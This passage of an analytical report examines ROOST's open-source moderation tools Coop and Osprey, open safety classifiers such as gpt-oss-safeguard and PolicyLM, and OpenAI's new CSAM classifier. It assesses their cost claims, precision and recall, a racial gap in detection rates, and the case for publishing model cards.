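Coop makes some of these approvals easier to get. OpenAI and other suppliers of free classifiers for new CSAM require applicants to be able to review what the classifier flags and report it to NCMEC. According to ROOST, Coop is the only free tool that provides both functions, so installing it lets a small platform meet this requirement, which might otherwise be expensive.

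Self-hosting also does not keep all of a platform's data in-house. A diagram in ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026), a case study of a messaging service, shows Coop checking content with OpenAI's Moderation API, which runs on OpenAI's servers. Kyodo controls what it sends, but some of its users' content leaves its systems, even though the article states that all the data Kyodo uses for safety stays within them.

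Platforms that don't want to run servers can pay for a hosted version of Coop from Musubi, a safety company, according to ROOST's *Coop* product page. Cove's customers had a similar arrangement, but a customer who leaves Musubi can keep using the same software elsewhere.

### What users report

The August 2026 README for ROOST's *Coop* named Kyodo, Notion and Musubi as organisations using the tool in production. Off Protocol's show notes also list Bluesky, but in the interview Garnett describes a demonstration copy and says that Bluesky's moderators work in Ozone, a different console.

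Kyodo has given the fullest account of using Coop. Its old review system had no queues, and its staff had to file every NCMEC report by hand, which its chief executive called "absolutely horrible". Kyodo now has six reviewers using Coop, which it runs for $260 a month. In one week they handled roughly 5,600 cases, including 99 that Coop closed automatically because they matched known chatbots. ROOST puts the saving at 60% "vs. other alternatives", which implies the alternatives would have cost about $650 a month.

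The $260 is believable, since it covers rented servers and ROOST charges nothing. In June, Shen put the cost at under $200. Between then and November, the total number of messages ever sent on Kyodo rose from over 150 million to over 700 million, so the bill seems to have grown much more slowly than the service. But the $260 leaves out the time of Kyodo's engineers, who struggled with incomplete documentation and needed help from ROOST's volunteers to reduce storage and fix errors. The saving is harder to assess, because ROOST does not name the alternatives or show what they would have included.

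ROOST also credits Coop with catching 19 threats to child safety in Kyodo's first two weeks of using it that "would have otherwise gone undetected". Kyodo reported all 19 to NCMEC. The old system could well have missed many of them, given its growing backlog. But Kyodo was already filing some reports before Coop, and ROOST does not give the earlier rate. It is also not known how many of the 19 reports NCMEC found useful, although ROOST arranged a working session between the two organisations to improve the reports. Kyodo was using Coop by June, so by November it should have had months of results, which would have been much more informative than two weeks.

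It is also unclear which part of Coop found these cases. Kyodo's diagram includes OpenAI's Moderation API but not HMA or Google's classifier. If the diagram is complete, the 19 reports are evidence that Coop's queues and reporting work, and perhaps that OpenAI's service does, but not that hash matching does.

The largest claimed saving comes from an adopter that ROOST does not name, which serves tens of millions of consumers and business users. In June, ROOST's *Coop 1.0* reported the organisation's estimate that moving to self-hosted Coop had cut its annual spending on safety tools by about 95%, which could well be true if it had been paying a large licence fee. By November, ROOST was describing the 95% as a cut in "the safety team's costs", which would normally include salaries. That is much less plausible, so the June wording is probably right. Nobody else can check the estimate, or tell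 whether they would save as much, without the company's name, its previous bill and the cost of its own engineers.

### Recognition as a Digital Public Good

On 9 November 2026, the Digital Public Goods Alliance added Coop to its registry of open technology, which governments, UN agencies and funders use to find software they can adopt. The alliance reviews each candidate against nine indicators, including an open licence, clear ownership, documentation, privacy, independence from any one supplier's platform and design that avoids harm. A candidate must also contribute to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and ROOST argued that Coop helps with health, gender equality and justice.

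The listing gives a public body useful evidence that it can legally use Coop and run it without depending on one company. None of the indicators ROOST describes measures how much abuse Coop finds or how good its reports are. According to the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *DPG Registry*, applicants supply evidence for their claims, and approval lasts one year before the alliance reassesses the project.

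ROOST calls Coop the first digital public good for trust and safety. Coop may be the first made specifically for safety teams, but the Digital Public Goods Alliance had already listed an open-source commenting platform whose entry cites its moderation features as a way to make the internet safer for women.

### Coop and Osprey are still separate

ROOST has long intended Coop and Osprey to work together. Moderators in Coop would see what Osprey had flagged, and their decisions would help improve Osprey's rules. In December 2025, Shen included "integrated feedback loops with Osprey" in Coop's roadmap for 2026. When version 1.0 came out in June, the two tools still operated independently, and ROOST said it was working on connecting them.

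Coop and Osprey do not appear to exchange data. ROOST's roadmap in late November 2026 listed no finished or planned link between them, and ROOST's stated priority had shifted to making each tool more reliable. A platform with spare engineers could build the link itself by writing an Osprey output sink that sends suspicious posts to Coop and turning Coop's webhooks into events for Osprey. A small team without spare engineers has to copy cases from one tool to the other or, more likely, use only Coop.

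## Detection models and how accurate they are

Osprey and Coop can act on a score, but platforms need detection models to assess what a message or picture contains. ROOST shares these models through the ROOST Model Community, which it presents on its home page as its detection library. The programme consists of a public GitHub repository, workshops and hackathons. Most of the models come from other organisations, including OpenAI, Roblox, the French AI company Mistral and smaller safety companies such as Zentropi and Musubi. The models have open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained models and run them on their own machines.

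### Models that read a platform's own policy

A conventional classifier learns its categories in training, from examples that its developers have labeled as, say, harassment or not. A platform that defines harassment differently has to collect its own examples and retrain the model. Roblox's open voice classifier works this way, so a gaming service for adults that tolerates swearing might get many unwanted flags.

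Some newer models take the policy as part of their input. For example, a birdwatching forum might ban posts that reveal where rare birds nest. No off-the-shelf classifier is likely to have a category for that, but the forum can describe the rule in a paragraph and give it to the model along with each post. If the forum later changes the rule, it edits the paragraph.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025. A developer gives the model a policy and the content to check, which can be a user's message, a chatbot's reply or a whole conversation. The model then writes out its reasoning and classifies the content, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. OpenAI first used the approach internally, and developed the public version with ROOST, Discord and the safety company SafetyKit. The model comes in two sizes, with roughly 20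 billion and 120 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and has the same open licence as Osprey.

The written reasoning can help explain the model's mistakes. If the model flags a post about sparrows, the forum can check whether it missed the word "rare", although a model's stated reasoning doesn't always match what produced its answer. Writing the reasoning also takes time. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) report in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* that generative models need seconds for each check. At two seconds each, checking every event on a network with Bluesky's average of about 520 events a second would mean running more than 1,000 checks at once. The model is free to download, but the hardware to run that many checks would be expensive.

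Musubi's PolicyLM-1.7B, which joined the ROOST Model Community on 6 October 2026, avoids most of this delay because it generates no text. The 1.7-billion-parameter model takes in a platform's policy and a message, and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of several categories in a single pass. A message on the birdwatching forum might score 0.91 for nest locations and 0.03 for spam. These scores work well with Coop's rules, but a moderator who disagrees with the 0.91 has no reasoning to examine.

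Ponak and colleagues describe PolicyLM as fast enough for live chat, but their announcement gives no accuracy score, price or response time. A good score would only partly show how accurate the model is, because a model that applies one company's harassment policy well may still misread another company's rule on a different subject.

ROOST and Musubi published a guide alongside the model to help platforms choose. It advises them to consider a model's accuracy on their own policy, its cost at their scale, its speed and how easily they can steer it when the policy changes. It also covers cascades, in which a small model checks everything and passes some cases to a larger one. A platform could use PolicyLM for the clear cases, gpt-oss-safeguard for the doubtful ones and a moderator for any that are still unclear. This saves money, but abuse that the small model confidently scores as harmless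 never reaches the larger one.

Musubi has an interest in the advice, since it made one of the models in the guide and sells a hosted version of Coop, but the emphasis on local testing is still sound. ROOST's *Does a model follow your rules?* (2026) asked participants in a workshop on 27 October to bring one set of rules and three to five examples to run through several models. Three to five examples are enough to expose a badly worded rule but far too few to measure an error rate.

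### Mila and young people's safety

ROOST also wants models for harms that arise in conversations with chatbots, which general content filters were not designed to recognise. In late May 2026 it signed a partnership with Mila, the Quebec AI institute founded by Yoshua Bengio, at a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris. The first goal, according to Mila (2026), is to detect exchanges that encourage self-harm or suicide and to direct young users towards support. The partners intend to work on violent extremism and child sexual exploitation later.

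Mila has since produced a suicide prevention guardrail, which ROOST describes as lightweight and able to work in real time. A model that flags too much can put vulnerable young people under surveillance when they are looking for help, while one that flags too little misses real crises, as François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*. The guardrail also has to distinguish talking about self-harm from promoting it.

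### Precision, recall and rare abuse

Precision is the share of flagged items that are abusive, and recall is the share of abusive items that the model flags. A platform that lowers its threshold for flagging will usually gain recall and lose precision, because it flags more abuse but also more harmless material.

High precision is hard to achieve when abuse is rare. In this invented example, a platform receives one million images, 100 of them abusive. Its classifier has 85% recall and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless images.

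| | Abusive images | Harmless images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 85 | about 1,000 | about 1,085 |
| Not flagged | 15 | about 998,900 | about 998,915 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 85 divided by 1,085, so about 8% of flagged images are abusive, even though the classifier wrongly flags just one harmless image in a thousand. If the platform banned people automatically, it would issue bans over about twelve harmless images for every abusive one, and might report innocent users for a serious crime. Human reviewers can prevent that by checking the roughly 1,085 flagged images instead of all one million. But they won't see the 15 abusive images the classifier missed unless they learn of them another way, such as through a user's report.

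A balanced test set can hide this problem. On a set of 1,000 abusive and 1,000 harmless images, the same classifier would flag 850 of the abusive ones and about one harmless one, for a precision of 99.9%. Precision is higher only because the mix of images has changed. According to ROOST, OpenAI gives a similar warning in the model card for its own CSAM classifier and explains why precision can look very different on real traffic.

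### OpenAI's CSAM classifier

OpenAI released the classifier on 16 November 2026, with a Coop connection ready at launch. It looks for new CSAM and gives a separate signal for whether an image may be AI-generated. A year earlier, OpenAI was using a classifier from Thorn to check uploads, according to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025).

Developers can build such a tool by training it on confirmed abuse images or by combining a nudity detector with a model that estimates age. The combined approach avoids handling material that is usually illegal to possess, but François and colleagues note that it can miss abuse when the child's face is out of view or the nudity is not explicit. NCMEC gave OpenAI controlled access to material from past cases, which OpenAI used to train its classifier.

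The classifier is free but does not have open weights. Approved organisations send images to OpenAI through an API, and OpenAI runs the model, so they can't download or retrain it as they could gpt-oss-safeguard. This restriction makes it harder for offenders to practise evading the classifier, but it also makes outsiders depend heavily on OpenAI's own account of how well it works.

OpenAI's model card (2026) covers offline and online tests and trials by early partners. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) gives the main results from the online tests and the partner trials.

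| Tester | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 48% fewer images flagged, with about the same number of abusive ones found | Precision compared with OpenAI's existing tool |
| fal, which hosts image-generating models | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM | Precision for the most confident flags |
| invideo AI, a video-making service | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often a flag led to enforcement |
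| SafetyKit | 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children detected | Recall for one type of material |

OpenAI ran its comparison on images that people had uploaded to ChatGPT, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026). OpenAI also reported that flagged images were about twice as likely as before to be abusive, but this is largely the 48% reduction expressed another way. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images to find 100 abusive ones, the new tool would flag 520 to find the same 100. Precision would rise from 10% to about 19% and reviewers would have much less work, but the tool would not find any more abuse.

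The comparison also provides little information about abusive images that both tools missed. In 2025, OpenAI said its experts reviewed content only when a classifier had flagged possible abuse. If that was still true during the test, images that neither tool flagged would not have been counted.

The 72% precision from fal is far higher than the 8% in the invented example. To match it while still finding 85 abusive images, the invented platform could wrongly flag only about 33 of its 999,900 harmless images. But fal's figure covers only high-confidence flags, and a strict threshold usually raises precision by letting more abuse through. A service that hosts image generators may also attract more attempts to make CSAM than an ordinary social network, which would raise precision too. SafetyKit's 90% applies only to drawings and animations, and the company had already worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard.

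### Whose abuse the classifier misses

The most worrying result is that the main detection signal missed far more abusive images of Black children than of others. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that it correctly flagged 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other reported groups. It therefore missed about 39% of the images tagged as Black and 10% to 16% of those in the other groups. If the test images resemble real ones, the classifier is roughly two and a half to four times as likely to miss the abuse of a Black child as that of a child in another group.

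The tags are estimates based on US racial categories, and Rodriguez and colleagues point out that these categories do not measure physical appearance. That makes the cause of the gap harder to find, but a gap of at least 23 percentage points is too large to dismiss as a labelling problem without evidence. It is probably not unique to OpenAI. University of Bristol researchers found that existing CSAM tools frequently perform worse for victims from underrepresented backgrounds, according to Safe Online's *Evaluating AI Tools with Ethics, Fairness, and Purpose in Mind*.

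Platforms can't easily correct for this themselves. Lowering the threshold for every image would catch more abuse of Black children, but it would also send reviewers many more harmless pictures. Lowering it only for Black children would require estimating the race of everyone in users' photographs. A better fix would have to come from OpenAI, probably through changes to the training data or the model.

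The classifier also performs worse on images of the youngest children. OpenAI has not tested it on video, so a platform that hosts mainly video has little basis for relying on it.

François and Shen of ROOST co-wrote the article that describes the racial gap with three other people. The product they were assessing comes from OpenAI, one of ROOST's funders, and plugs into ROOST's own software. The article's title and tone are warm, but they explain the gap clearly and call on OpenAI to investigate its causes and show improvement. Their praise is mainly for OpenAI's decision to publish the figures, which deserves credit but is not independent evidence that the classifier works well.

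### Why developers hesitate to publish model cards

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. The cards are now standard in much of the AI industry, but ROOST says OpenAI's model card is the first for a CSAM classifier.

In April 2026, François and ROOST's Vinay Rao joined Mitchell and two other researchers in calling for developers of child safety tools to publish this information. They argue that a team that knows which images its classifier handles poorly can send more of those images to human reviewers, and that without this knowledge it may set its thresholds badly. Buyers often can't even find out whether a developer trained its tool on real abuse images or combined nudity detection with age estimation. In the experience of François and colleagues, organisations routinely give up on child safety tools because they can't evaluate them or work out how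 to integrate them.

Developers have been reluctant to publish their classifiers' results because they fear criticism and legal liability, and the first to publish has no competitors' figures to make its own look normal. François and colleagues call this a "tragedy of first movers". For example, OpenAI is open to criticism for its 61.3% on images of Black children, although rivals that haven't published a figure might do worse.

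Buyers have little power to demand more, because fewer than five commercial classifiers exist for new CSAM, and Thorn's Safer and Google's Content Safety API account for most of the use that platforms disclose. Testing is also difficult because, as OpenAI notes, US law forbids developers from stress-testing their models even with simulated CSAM.

Another objection is that publishing a model's weaknesses helps offenders exploit them. François and colleagues reply with the comparison to cybersecurity that ROOST's supporters also use to defend open code. The comparison is weaker here because anyone who tests a live platform with abuse images risks being reported to the authorities. Even so, a detection rate for an age group gives an offender almost no help in getting a particular picture past the model, and it is very useful to a safety team. Knowing that a tool hasn't been tested on video helps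 an offender more, but platforms need that information at least as much.

ROOST is using Coop to put some pressure on suppliers to publish evidence about their classifiers. Coop has a space for a model card beside every outside classifier it connects to, and the fields stay empty if the supplier has published nothing. Platforms can then easily see that evidence is missing, though a small platform with only two free classifiers to choose from may have to accept this.

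### Rebecca Portnoff's study

In its model card, OpenAI calls for shared, independent testing of CSAM detection systems. Six days earlier, ROOST had announced its own study of their accuracy, led by Portnoff, its first scientific fellow. The study has no results yet, but ROOST says it will also produce a practical guide to evaluating detection tools.

A fair comparison would need to run the tools on the same images and report both precision and recall, with separate results for different groups of children. Few researchers can legally hold these images. To get around this, François and colleagues have proposed that a trusted body such as NCMEC keep verified images on a closed server. Developers would submit their models and get back results in a standard format, without seeing the images. Developers would have to agree to take part, and those with the weakest tools have the least reason to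 do so.

Portnoff knows the field well, partly because she used to be head of data science at Thorn (Forensic Focus, *Dr. Rebecca Portnoff, Head of Data Science, Thorn*). If the study covers the best-known classifiers, she will be judging her former employer's product and those of ROOST's funders.
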